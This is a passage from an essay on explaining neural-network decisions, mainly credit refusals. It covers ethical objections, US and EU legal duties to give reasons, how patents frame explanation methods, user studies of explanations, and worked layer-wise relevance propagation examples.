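A doctor who acts on a network's prediction may be legally and morally responsible for it. It is fair to hold the doctor responsible only if the doctor can tell when to overrule the network. To do that, the doctor needs a rationale before treatment starts and must be able to check it against other knowledge. For example, if the rationale highlights a watermark on an X-ray, the doctor can disregard the prediction.

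McDermid and colleagues warn that an interpretation that looks more rigorous or complete than it is will lead to unjustified trust. A doctor who trusts such an interpretation has the same responsibility as before but less control, and may later defend a reason that had nothing to do with the prediction. A doctor who is given no reason, but knows how often the network is wrong about similar patients, may be better off.

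### Do after-the-fact rationales keep their promise?

Babic and Cohen accept that people want guidance, the actual reasons for a decision, and grounds for praise or blame, but they argue that most explainable AI delivers none of these. They say its explanations aren't unique and come after the fact, and they call its methods "insincere-by-design".

The charge of insincerity is fair against a sentence generator that has learned what explanations usually sound like. It is much weaker against a counterfactual such as "With credit use of 0.2 you would have got the loan", because anyone who can run the network can check it, and it isn't offered as a report of the network's reasoning. Giving an explanation after the decision isn't a fault in itself either. Judges often write out their reasons after reaching a view, and people still reasonably ask whether those were the real reasons.

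The problem that a decision can have more than one sufficient reason is harder to dismiss. The lender has two sufficient grounds for refusing the applicant at (2, 1), and a letter that presented one of them as *the* reason would be misleading. When several reasons are true, the lender can pick the one least likely to provoke a complaint. Giving the applicant more than one reason would help, until the letter became too long to use.

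Babic and Cohen prefer models that people can understand directly, such as linear regressions and shallow decision trees. They concede that these models are sometimes less accurate, including in some medical cases, and they want policymakers to face this trade-off openly. A simple model is attractive for a lender with a handful of inputs. But when the loss of accuracy is large, it partly harms the people whom the simpler model wrongly refuses or misdiagnoses, and they might prefer a correct decision with a poor explanation.

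### Robbins's catch and the unexplained medicine

The philosopher Scott Robbins holds that the explanations now possible never meet an ethical need. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), he argues that the need for reasons depends on the decision and the harm it might do, whoever or whatever makes it. Many networks do low-risk jobs that need no explanation. When a decision does need one, he argues, the rationale is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable. That person could write an ordinary program that uses those considerations, which would make the network redundant.

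Robbins is right about the fictional hospital benefit, since a few lines of code can apply its six conditions. But knowing which considerations are acceptable is different from knowing how to combine them. A lender may be sure that late payments are relevant without knowing how much weight to give them relative to credit use. People can also recognise a bad reason without being able to write down the good ones. A radiologist can't state a complete rule for finding tumours but knows that a watermark isn't a sign of one. "Never" therefore looks too strong. Robbins's argument does show that someone still has to judge whether the reason given in a rationale is a good one.

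Another objection is that doctors already use treatments they can't explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors rely on such drugs because careful studies show that they help. If a diagnostic network has passed tests of similar quality, insisting on an explanation could deprive patients of a better diagnosis.

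The comparison with aspirin is persuasive for tools meant to benefit the person they assess. A patient wants the tumour found, and can refuse a treatment. A lender assesses applicants largely for its own protection, and a refused applicant has consented only to being assessed. The lender also has worse evidence than a drug trial provides, because a trial follows both patients who took the drug and patients who didn't, while a lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. And a refusal on racist grounds wrongs the applicant in a way that aspirin's mechanism can't wrong a patient.

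Average accuracy can hide failures, as it did with Steging and colleagues' benefit networks, which failed on the distance condition. Average results in drug trials can also hide failures if nobody checks the subgroups. So a good accuracy record reduces a doctor's need for a rationale, but does little for an applicant who wants to contest a mistake or know what to change.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

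American lenders were required to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used neural networks. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or to cite internal policy.

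The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered. The lender must include every principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness is unclear. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, though it advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

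The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires that a consumer entitled to see a credit score also receive the key factors that lowered it, in order of importance. There are generally no more than four, though the number of recent credit enquiries can be a fifth. Scoring companies state these factors as reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "too many accounts with balances". They often select the codes by comparing the consumer's points with a reference value.

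The form of an attribution suits these duties because it is a ranked list of factors. The choice of method matters, though, because the four measures disagree about the applicant at (2, 1), and Regulation B doesn't prescribe any of them. A counterfactual alone is riskier for the lender, because if it mentions only things the applicant can change, it may omit a principal reason such as a short credit history.

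The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to complex algorithms in a May 2022 circular. It said that lenders may not use a model that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also noted that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, so lenders that rely on such methods must be able to validate the approximation. In a second circular, in September 2023, the Bureau told lenders not to choose the closest reason on its sample form if it isn't the real one.

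Circulars are easier to withdraw than regulations, and in May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on any circular.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the basis is contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

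Lenders often buy scores from other firms, so it was unclear who had made the automated decision. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court of Justice settled this in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

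CK's case was about what "meaningful information" means. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the following:

- the data about CK that it had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that it gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule for the six months before and after hers, so she could check the answer.

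The CJEU instead held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must show the person which of their data the firm used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, but the complexity of the system doesn't release the firm from its duty. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how it arrived at the assessment that counted against CK.

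The words "actually applied" mean that the reasons given must be faithful. A fluent sentence that cites employment would fail if employment isn't an input. A complete list of the weights would also fail, even though it is accurate.

The Court cautiously endorsed counterfactuals, saying that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The applicant at (0.4, 0.3), for example, might be told that credit use of 0.2 would have led to a loan. Such an explanation fits the Court's view that the right exists to let people contest decisions, but it discloses little about how the lender combines the inputs.

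Attributions are less certain to be adequate as reasons. They show which data mattered, and a lender can list them briefly. But "credit use: 2/3" is hard to understand without an explanation of the baseline and the method, and it doesn't tell the applicant what decision different data would have produced. A lender would probably need to add a plain description of the procedure.

### When the explanation is a trade secret

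Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secret protection meant it didn't have to tell CK any more. A scoring formula can easily qualify as a trade secret under European Union law, which requires that the information isn't generally known or easily accessible in the relevant trade, that it has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The Court held that a firm that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion because the interests must be weighed case by case.

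Counterfactuals reveal no weights, but they do leak information. The two given to the applicant at (0.4, 0.3) place the points (0.2, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.1) on the lender's boundary between acceptance and refusal. Anyone who guesses that the boundary is a straight line can draw it through both points and learn the rule for every applicant. A real network with many inputs has a far more complicated boundary, but a competitor could collect many more counterfactuals. A lender therefore has a reason to limit how many it gives, although applicants benefit from having several.

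Patenting a method of producing rationales only partly solves the problem of secrecy. The patent publishes a description of the method, so the owner can't cite secrecy to avoid describing it to an applicant the network judges. But the network's weights and training data may well remain secret if a skilled person can carry out the invention without them. Applicants may therefore still dispute whether they are allowed to see enough to check the rationales.

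### Article 86 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains another right to an explanation. According to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, it covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, except the systems in point 2 of that list. The list includes credit scoring of individuals. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

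Article 86 applies only where no other European Union law already provides this right. BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply whenever the GDPR right to an explanation does. It would then be useful mainly for decisions in which a person plays a real part. For example, a loan officer might look at a score, consider the applicant's savings and refuse the loan. The GDPR right may not cover that refusal, but Article 86 could.

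The applicant is entitled to know how much the score influenced the loan officer and what else did. Attributions and counterfactuals describe only the score, so neither would be enough here. An attribution could supply some of the main elements of the decision, and a counterfactual could make them easier to understand, but the organisation has to supply the rest. BEUC wants official guidelines that encourage organisations to explain such decisions without waiting for a request, and that require those that think they owe no explanation to give reasons for refusing within a short deadline.

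It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the Act's Chapter III rules on classifying high-risk systems, and most duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the postponement doesn't mention. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI*, warns clients against assuming that every deadline has moved.

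Read literally, Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Another amendment supports the later date. For high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules begin, the Act will apply to most operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Every credit model in use today is in this group, so a lender that leaves its model unchanged could avoid Article 86 even after 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply.

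The GDPR already protects a loan applicant whose refusal was fully automated, but an applicant whose loan officer gave the automated score only modest weight may have to wait until Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies.

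## How the wish for reasons becomes a technical problem

A patent has to claim steps or a machine, so its drafter must turn a person's wish to know why a network refused their application into something a computer lacks. Drafters usually start with a harm, or with people's mistrust of a system, and blame it on the network's opacity. They then restate the problem as an output the network doesn't give or a property it doesn't have, and claim the steps that supply it, often with no mention of the person who wanted the reason.

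### From a refused borrower to a cheaper calculation

*Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Networks* (2016), a patent application by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, follows this pattern closely. Its description begins with banks that use machine learning to classify credit applicants. Fraunhofer says the main drawback of such systems is that they usually don't show why they classified someone as not creditworthy. It says explanations would let people verify the system's reasoning and would give more information to the human expert, "e.g. banker, venture capital investor or medical doctor". It doesn't mention the refused borrower among those who would benefit.

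Fraunhofer then attributes the drawback to the non-linear steps between the input and the output, and changes the example to a network that classifies a photograph as a shark without showing that the fin was the main reason. The user now lacks a specific output, a map with a number for each pixel, which an engineer can work on producing.

But other researchers had already produced such maps. Fraunhofer finds their methods too narrow or too vague. One worked only for a particular kind of image network, and another relied on a comparison point that its developers hadn't specified. Fraunhofer concludes that there is still a need for a "robust, easy to implement and widely applicable" way to assign the scores. The invention's stated aim is a method that applies to more kinds of network "and/or lowers the computational efforts".

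The "and/or" means that a method could achieve this object by saving computing time alone, even if no banker could check a decision any better than before. This wording is legitimate, because inventive step depends on what an invention adds to earlier work, and the earlier work already included ways to explain a classification. Once a field has explanations, an inventor can no longer present their absence as the problem and has to say what was wrong with them. Still, someone who reads only the first page could easily think that Fraunhofer's invention solves the borrower's problem.

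### Equifax and the codes that lenders must send

The credit reporting company Equifax starts from a legal duty. In its patent family *Optimizing neural networks for risk assessment*, which goes back to 2015, it wants one network to produce both accurate credit scores and correct "adverse action codes", the reason codes that American consumers receive.

Lenders had long used logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Reason codes are easy to assign with such a model because raising a given input always moves the score in the same direction. Equifax points out that the same rules for assigning codes may give inaccurate results for a neural network, where raising an input can increase the score in one range and lower it in another.

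Suppose a lender's network raises the refusal score as credit use goes from 0 to 2, then lowers it above 2 because the heaviest users in the training data were mostly rich people who repaid. The old rules might send an applicant at 3 the code "credit use too high". If the applicant then cut their credit use to 2, their refusal score would rise.

Equifax adjusts the network until each input can move the score in only one direction, which makes it monotone. Equifax thus restates the problem as a missing property of the network, whereas Fraunhofer described a missing output. Equifax also mentions that consumers could use the codes to change their behaviour and improve their scores, which is closer to the applicant's own interest than anything in Fraunhofer's account of the problem.

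Monotonicity doesn't guarantee that benefit, though. The capped credit score from the earlier sections is already monotone, since neither input can lower it, yet the applicant at (2, 1) can pay off all their credit without changing the score. In a monotone network, following a code never lowers the score, but it may not raise it either.

Equifax lists age, gender and income among the possible inputs. It adds that inputs should be ones the relevant legal framework authorises, so it leaves the question of fair inputs to the law.

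### Models that companies can't deploy

FICO, the American company behind a widely used credit score, gives a commercial reason for making models explainable. According to FICO's *Deep Dive*, an article about one of its patent-pending techniques, organisations often don't use promising models because nobody can explain them, which makes them incompatible with regulated industries. In this account, the harm falls on the company that can't use its model.

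FICO looks for the remedy in the network's latent features, meaning the values that the inner neurons compute. Zoldi and Rahman (2019), in *System and method for generating explainable latent features of machine learning models*, describe inner features that people can interpret. A company can take these features out of the network and use them in a simpler model such as a scorecard, which they claim gives more predictive power than conventional methods. In *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable* (2025), a presentation that cites two patent applications, FICO attributes the problem to the dense connections of the inner layers. It promises a new way of training the network and "human traceable and readable reasons" for each inner feature.

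The titles of such patents can mislead readers. *Attributing reasons to predictive model scores with local mutual information* (Kennel and Zoldi, 2025), a FICO patent with 20 claims, refers to reasons in its title, but its first claim opens with a system for "providing insights about a machine learning model". The word "insights" excludes very little, so a competitor who wants to know what the patent covers has to look at what the processors must do to provide them.

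### Explaining a different model

Two IBM documents use the language of reasons for quite different purposes. *Generating result explanations for neural networks* (Verma, Calo and Chakraborty, 2020) describes a method that trains one model to produce an output and a second model to produce the same output. When somebody asks how the first model makes its decisions, the method provides an explanation of the second.

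Here the wish for a reason has become a wish for a model that is easier to explain. The risk is that a true account of the steps in one model can be false of another, as with networks A and B. A second model trained on examples may not even give the same outputs as the first for every input. Bhujabal, Venkatraman and colleagues, in *Method to explain factors influencing AI predictions with deep neural networks*, also train other models on the same data as the network whose results they want to explain.

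The other IBM document, *Facilitating extraction of individual customer level rationales utilizing deep learning neural networks* (Murali, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), is a patent on a method that groups the inputs to match a company's operating practices, calculates how much each group contributes for each customer, and tests what would happen under other practices. The method then sends recommended actions to whoever is responsible for the practice, or to consumers. A telephone company could use it to find out that slow repairs are driving a customer away. This is a management problem, and the abstract contains no appeal to trust, law or ethics.

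### Oracle, Microsoft and the missing duty

Oracle's filings show how far the stated aim can be from the engineering problem. *Microsoft Peels Back the Layers of Its Deep Learning Models*, an article in the business newsletter The Daily Upside, reported that Oracle had sought to patent "human understandable insights" for neural networks. The newsletter's *Oracle Patent Strengthens Software as It Plays AI Catch-Up* covers another Oracle application, on counterfactuals, and quotes its aim as helping users "understand why a machine learning model produced a particular inference".

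Prosecution Insights' *Local Permutation Importance* tracks a third application, from Oracle, through the United States patent office. Its title calls the invention "a stable, linear-time local machine learning feature attributor", where "linear-time" means that computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the task. The title presents the invention as a better calculation and doesn't mention anyone who might read the result. Oracle has not yet obtained a patent with this framing. In April 2026, almost five years after filing, the application was in its fifth round of examination and faced objections to its subject matter and obviousness.

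A fourth Oracle application, listed in Prosecution Insights' *Adversarial Corruption for Attribution-Based Explanations Validation*, concerns checking whether such explanations are valid. Oracle evidently regards the check as a separate invention. That makes sense commercially, but it means someone can own a method of producing explanations without claiming any way to check them.

Microsoft's filing, on models that process images, supports a different use. According to The Daily Upside, such a tool could help developers find out why a model gave wrong answers or reproduced biases, and retrain it. *Techniques for Interpretable ML*, a survey article, distinguishes this use from explanations meant to increase end users' trust. A developer debugging a network needs a faithful explanation and can cope with a complicated one, while someone trying to win users' trust may do better with one that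 is merely plausible.

None of these statements of the problem depends on the lender *owing* the applicant a reason. Fraunhofer comes close with its example of the refused borrower, and Equifax is responding to a law partly meant to protect borrowers. A drafter can mention the duty in the description, but it would be hard to claim, because it belongs to the lender, who fulfils it only by sending the applicant a true list of factors, not just by having a computer calculate one.

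### One claim, phrase by phrase

The patent catalogue Patent Forecast lists a patent on "interpreting an artificial intelligence (AI) model prediction". The steps in its first claim end by producing a sentence, so if any claim requires a person to understand something, this one ought to. The earlier steps perform a calculation on one set of inputs, and the later steps repeat it on a second set and turn the results into the sentence.

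| Words of the claim | What they require |
|---|---|
| "interpreting" a prediction | A purpose, with no step of its own |
| "feeding a second set of input features to the AI model" | A calculation |
| "obtaining a second set of raw output predictions" | A calculation |
| "determining a second set of impact scores" | A calculation, by any formula based on the predictions |
| "feeding" the scores "to the neural network" | A calculation by a second network, which produces the words |
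| "generating a sentence" | A calculation that ends in words |
| "describing the AI model's behavior" | Possibly a true sentence |

The steps in the table don't include displaying the sentence, so a lender that saved every sentence in a log nobody opened would still carry out all of them. The steps also don't require anyone to understand the sentence.

Whether the claim requires a faithful explanation depends on the word "describing". Suppose a lender calculates the impact scores by removal, which gives (0, 0) for the applicant at (2, 1), and the second network generates "Neither your credit use nor your late payments affected your score." The lender has used impact scores and generated a sentence about the model's behaviour, but the sentence is badly misleading. The second network might even cite a short employment history, which isn't an input, because nothing in the quoted steps requires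 the sentence to agree with the scores.

A lender sued for infringement could argue that a false sentence doesn't describe the model's behaviour. The patent owner would answer that an inaccurate description is still a description in the ordinary sense of the word. The owner probably has the better argument, unless the patent's written description makes accuracy part of the invention. The lender's defence would also require it to prove that its own explanations were false.

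### Replacing "explanation" with "relevance score"

The software company SAP has applied for a patent on passing relevance back through a network. The abstract of *Method and System for Local Explainability of Neural Network Prediction Field* (2023) describes a method that runs the network on an input vector, uses the output to determine a first relevance score, and derives the scores in the layers from it. In the last steps of SAP's claim, as reproduced by Prosecution Insights, the computer puts the relevance of the input features into a "local explainability dataset" and then generates "a local explanation of a prediction" from that dataset.

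If the last step of the claim said "relevance score" instead of "local explanation", it would add almost nothing, because the computer would already have calculated the relevance scores. The claim would therefore be broader. For example, a competitor might calculate the scores only to find inputs that the network doesn't need, and delete them to make the network faster. With the claim as written, that competitor can argue that it never generates an explanation, but it would lose that argument if the wording changed.

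Replacing "explanation" with "relevance scores" would narrow a claim that covered generating an explanation by any method, because that claim would also cover counterfactuals and written sentences, many of which involve no relevance scores. The effect of the word "explanation" on a claim's scope therefore depends on whether the claim's other steps already require the scores. A claim that covered any method would also be much easier to defeat with earlier work.

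Prosecution Insights also quotes a claim in which the replacement would change nothing. The computer determines an "interpretability score" for each data field used to train a network. In the claim's wording, the score is "indicative of a relevance" of that field. It measures whether the field matters to the network, and even a high score doesn't require any person to find anything interpretable.

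### What a measurable result would look like

A drafter who wanted "interpretable to humans" to mean something testable could start with simulatability. In *Towards Human-Compatible XAI* (2022), this means that a person can run the model in their head, which is close to what Zerilli calls fathomable. Neural networks fail that test, but an experimenter can still ask people to predict a network's outputs, with and without rationales, and measure the difference:

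gain = share of outputs predicted correctly with rationales − share predicted correctly without them.

A careless experiment can exaggerate this gain. If the rationale is "refused because of late payments", people can copy the prediction from it without understanding anything. The experimenter therefore has to ask them to predict the decision for other inputs, such as the same applicant with one detail changed. The choice of cases also matters, because ordinary cases can hide a failure, as they did with the hospital benefit networks.

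The applicant at (2, 1) makes a good test question. People could be told that integrated gradients attributes 2/3 of the score to credit use and 1/3 to late payments, then asked whether the lender would approve the loan if credit use fell to zero. Many would probably say yes, because subtracting 2/3 from 1 gives a score below 0.5. The correct answer is no, and people who know that the network adds the two inputs and caps the sum at 1 would get it right.

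A second measure is whether people catch the network's errors. The experimenter counts how often they accept its wrong predictions and how often they accept its right ones. A good rationale leads people to accept fewer wrong predictions without accepting fewer right ones. If they accept more of both, the rationale has only made them more trusting.

A patent could in principle claim a method that raises users' accuracy in predicting the network's outputs on altered inputs by at least 20 percentage points, but few inventors would want that claim. A competitor would have to run an experiment to find out whether it infringed, and the result might differ between loan officers and applicants. The inventor would also have to show that the improvement held for all the networks and users the claim covered. A claim to a calculation avoids these difficulties, because anyone can check whether a computer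 performs it.

### Do explanations help people?

Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran almost exactly the first kind of test in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). They collected more than 2,100 answers from 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One classifier labeled film reviews as positive or not, and another predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In one version of the test, the students predicted outputs, studied examples with explanations, and then predicted again without the explanations. In the other, they saw an input with its output and explanation, and predicted the classifier's output after a change to that input.

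Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 students and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME raised the students' accuracy in predicting the model's output on personal data by about 11 percentage points, and a method based on similar examples helped them predict how changes to an input would affect the output. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed smaller benefits. The students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help them, so a satisfaction survey would be weak evidence that an invention makes a network interpretable.

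In a much larger set of experiments, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested how well people could predict a model's estimates and catch its mistakes. A total of 3,800 participants worked with models that estimated the prices of New York apartments from either two or eight features, and saw either the whole formula or only its result. People who saw a formula with two features were better at predicting the model's estimates. But people who saw a formula were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had overloaded them.

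These were linear models, so the formulas were completely faithful. The formulas helped people predict the model but didn't make them good at catching errors, which is what a doctor or a loan officer most needs to do.

The best evidence about doctors comes from a randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The 457 participants, who included physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in the elderly. Half the participants also saw heat maps of the chest X-ray. For the biased model, these maps highlighted areas irrelevant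 to the diagnosis.

| What the participants saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0 per cent without any AI. The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 percentage points lost to the biased model, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A rationale ought to be most useful in this situation, because the reason shown is bad and the person looking at it is qualified to reject it. The participants took part through an online survey, and with a real patient's X-ray they might look harder but might also have less time.

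Explanations do sometimes help people catch errors. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), ran five experiments with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's suggestion easy to check, people were less likely to accept a wrong answer. When checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze, the explanation helped much less.

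A maze solution is easier to check than a loan decision, because anyone can trace the suggested path and see whether it reaches the exit. A radiologist can similarly check for a watermark on an X-ray, though the results for the biased model suggest that many wouldn't. A loan applicant who reads "credit use: 2/3" can check that the lender has the right figure for their credit, but can't check the 2/3 without access to the network.

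## Tracing the output back to the inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is one of the best-known ways to calculate shares such as "credit use: 2/3". It starts with the network's output and passes it back, neuron by neuron, until every input has a share. Bach, Binder and colleagues published the method in July 2015 in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Fraunhofer and the Technical University of Berlin had applied for a patent that March, naming five of the paper's six authors as inventors.

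### The rule for passing relevance back

LRP needs a trained network, one input, and a record of what every neuron computed for that input. It doesn't change or retrain the network. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to the network's output. It divides this among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its sum. If neuron *i* has the value *a*ᵢ, and the connection from *i* to *j* has the weight *w*ᵢⱼ, then *i* contributes *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ, and *j* sends back to it

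*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = *R*ⱼ × *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / Σₕ *a*ₕ*w*ₕⱼ,

where the sum runs over all the neurons *h* that feed *j*. A neuron that feeds several others adds up what they send it and divides the total in the same way. The idea, as *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) puts it, is that a neuron is relevant if it contributes to neurons that are relevant themselves.

Because each neuron passes on exactly the relevance it received, the relevance in every layer adds up to the output. Bach and colleagues compare this to a conservation law. For a photograph, the method gives each pixel a number, positive if the pixel counted towards the class and negative if it counted against it. Software can colour the pixels by these numbers to make a heat map. The patent application, *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Networks*, describes using the same method on words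 in a text and on tables of companies' financial data, where a program could pick out the entries with the highest scores.

Bach and colleagues assume a classifier whose output is zero when it is completely undecided, so they would subtract 0.5 from a probability before dividing it among the inputs. The lender's cut-off is also 0.5, so for an applicant who scores 1, their method would divide only 0.5. The examples below divide the whole score, which makes them comparable with the earlier measures.

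Conservation doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the inventors acknowledge. One rule they describe divides the output in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign. The simple classifier from earlier gave its photograph 3 points for "cat" because of the fur and −1 because of the ear shape, a total of 2. The rule would assign 1.5 to the fur and 0.5 to the ears. These still add up to 2, but the ears now appear to support "cat". Bach and colleagues conclude that conservation doesn't make a division unique or even meaningful. They define LRP as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy, with different results.

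### The applicant at (2, 1)

In network B, the first inner neuron computes 3 and the second computes 2, and the output is 3 − 2 = 1. The output neuron therefore sends a relevance of 3 to the first and −2 to the second. Each inner neuron received 2 from credit use and 1 from late payments, so each sends two-thirds of its relevance to credit use and one-third to late payments.

- Credit use: 2/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 2 = 2/3
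- Late payments: 1/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 2 = 1/3

This is the same answer that integrated gradients gives. But the second neuron computes 2 + 1 − 1, and the formula left out the −1. Engineers call a fixed number like this a bias, and there are at least two ways to take it into account.

One option is to assign the bias its own share of the relevance. The second neuron then divides its relevance of −2 in the proportions 2 : 1 : −1, so credit use gets −2, late payments get −1 and the bias gets 1. The first neuron contributes 2 to credit use and 1 to late payments, so both inputs total 0. This attributes the whole score to the bias, which is the same for every applicant.

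The other is to split the bias evenly among the neuron's inputs before dividing. The contributions to the second neuron become 2 − 1/2 = 3/2 and 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and it sends back −3/2 and −1/2. Credit use gets 2 − 3/2 = 1/2, and late payments get 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. These match this applicant's Shapley values only by coincidence. At (0.9, 0.3), the even split still gives one half each, while the Shapley values are 0.8 and 0.2.

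Network A computes the same score with one inner neuron, which is inactive here because its sum is −2. The output is therefore just the output neuron's bias of 1. If only inputs can receive relevance, the formula divides zero by zero. The usual fix adds a small number to the denominator, but then neither the inner neuron nor the inputs receive any relevance. If the bias keeps its share, it receives all the relevance, again leaving none for the inputs. Under the even split, the inner neuron receives the whole bias, and so a relevance of 1, because it is the output neuron's only input. The inner neuron's own inputs contribute −2 + 1/2 = −3/2 and −1 + 1/2 = −1/2, so they receive relevances of 3/4 and 1/4.

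| Treatment of the bias | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | (0, 0), with 1 lost | (2/3, 1/3) |
| Keeps its share | (0, 0), with 1 on the bias | (0, 0), with 1 on the bias |
| Split evenly among the inputs | (3/4, 1/4) | (1/2, 1/2) |

The lender can thus give four different explanations for one refusal without changing any prediction. The explanations also differ for the milder refusal at (0.4, 0.3), even though the score there is just the sum of the inputs. Five of the six combinations attribute 0.4 to credit use and 0.3 to late payments, but the even split in network A attributes about 0.23 and 0.47. A letter based on that split would name late payments as the main factor, although credit use added more to the score.

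The middle row is the same for both networks because the rule amounts to multiplying each input by the gradient, which depends only on the function the network computes. An active ReLU neuron's value equals its sum, including the bias, so the denominator cancels on the way back and only the weights remain. The rule also shares the gradient's weakness of giving every input a score of zero for an applicant far above the cap.

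Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) show in *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* that, in a ReLU network without biases, the products of each input and its gradient add up exactly to the output. Such a network doubles its output whenever all its inputs double. A refusal score capped at 1 can't keep doubling, so the lender's network needs biases, and someone has to decide how to handle the relevance assigned to them.

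Montavon and colleagues say they want a functional understanding of a network, which characterises its behaviour without trying to explain its inner workings. By that standard, networks A and B should get the same rationale, but two of the three rules give them different ones. Someone who wants a rationale to reflect a network's steps as well as its function could accept differences between the columns of the table. But network B's steps are the same in every row, and its rationale still depends on which rule an engineer prefers.

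### When contributions nearly cancel

The basic formula can also produce absurdly large numbers. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 1 received 1.01 from one input and −1 from another. The sum is 0.01, so the neuron sends back 101 to the first and −100 to the second. These shares correctly add up to 1, but each is about a hundred times the size of the relevance being divided.

A stabilised version of the rule adds a number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum:

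*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = *R*ⱼ × *z*ᵢⱼ / (*z*ⱼ + ε · sign(*z*ⱼ)),

where *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ and *z*ⱼ is the sum of the contributions. With ε = 1, the neuron in the example sends back 1 and about −0.99. These are sensible sizes, but they add up to about 0.01, so 99 per cent of the relevance has disappeared.

Another version divides the positive and negative contributions separately, so that they can't cancel:

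*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = *R*ⱼ × (α *z*⁺ᵢⱼ / *z*⁺ⱼ − β *z*⁻ᵢⱼ / *z*⁻ⱼ), with α − β = 1.

*z*⁺ and *z*⁻ stand for the positive and negative parts. With α = 2 and β = 1, the neuron sends back 2 and −1. With α = 1 and β = 0, it sends back 1 and 0, so the input that counted against the result drops out of the rationale. Setting α − β = 1 preserves the total as long as a neuron has both positive and negative contributions. If all the contributions are positive, α = 2 doubles the relevance, unless the software handles that case separately.

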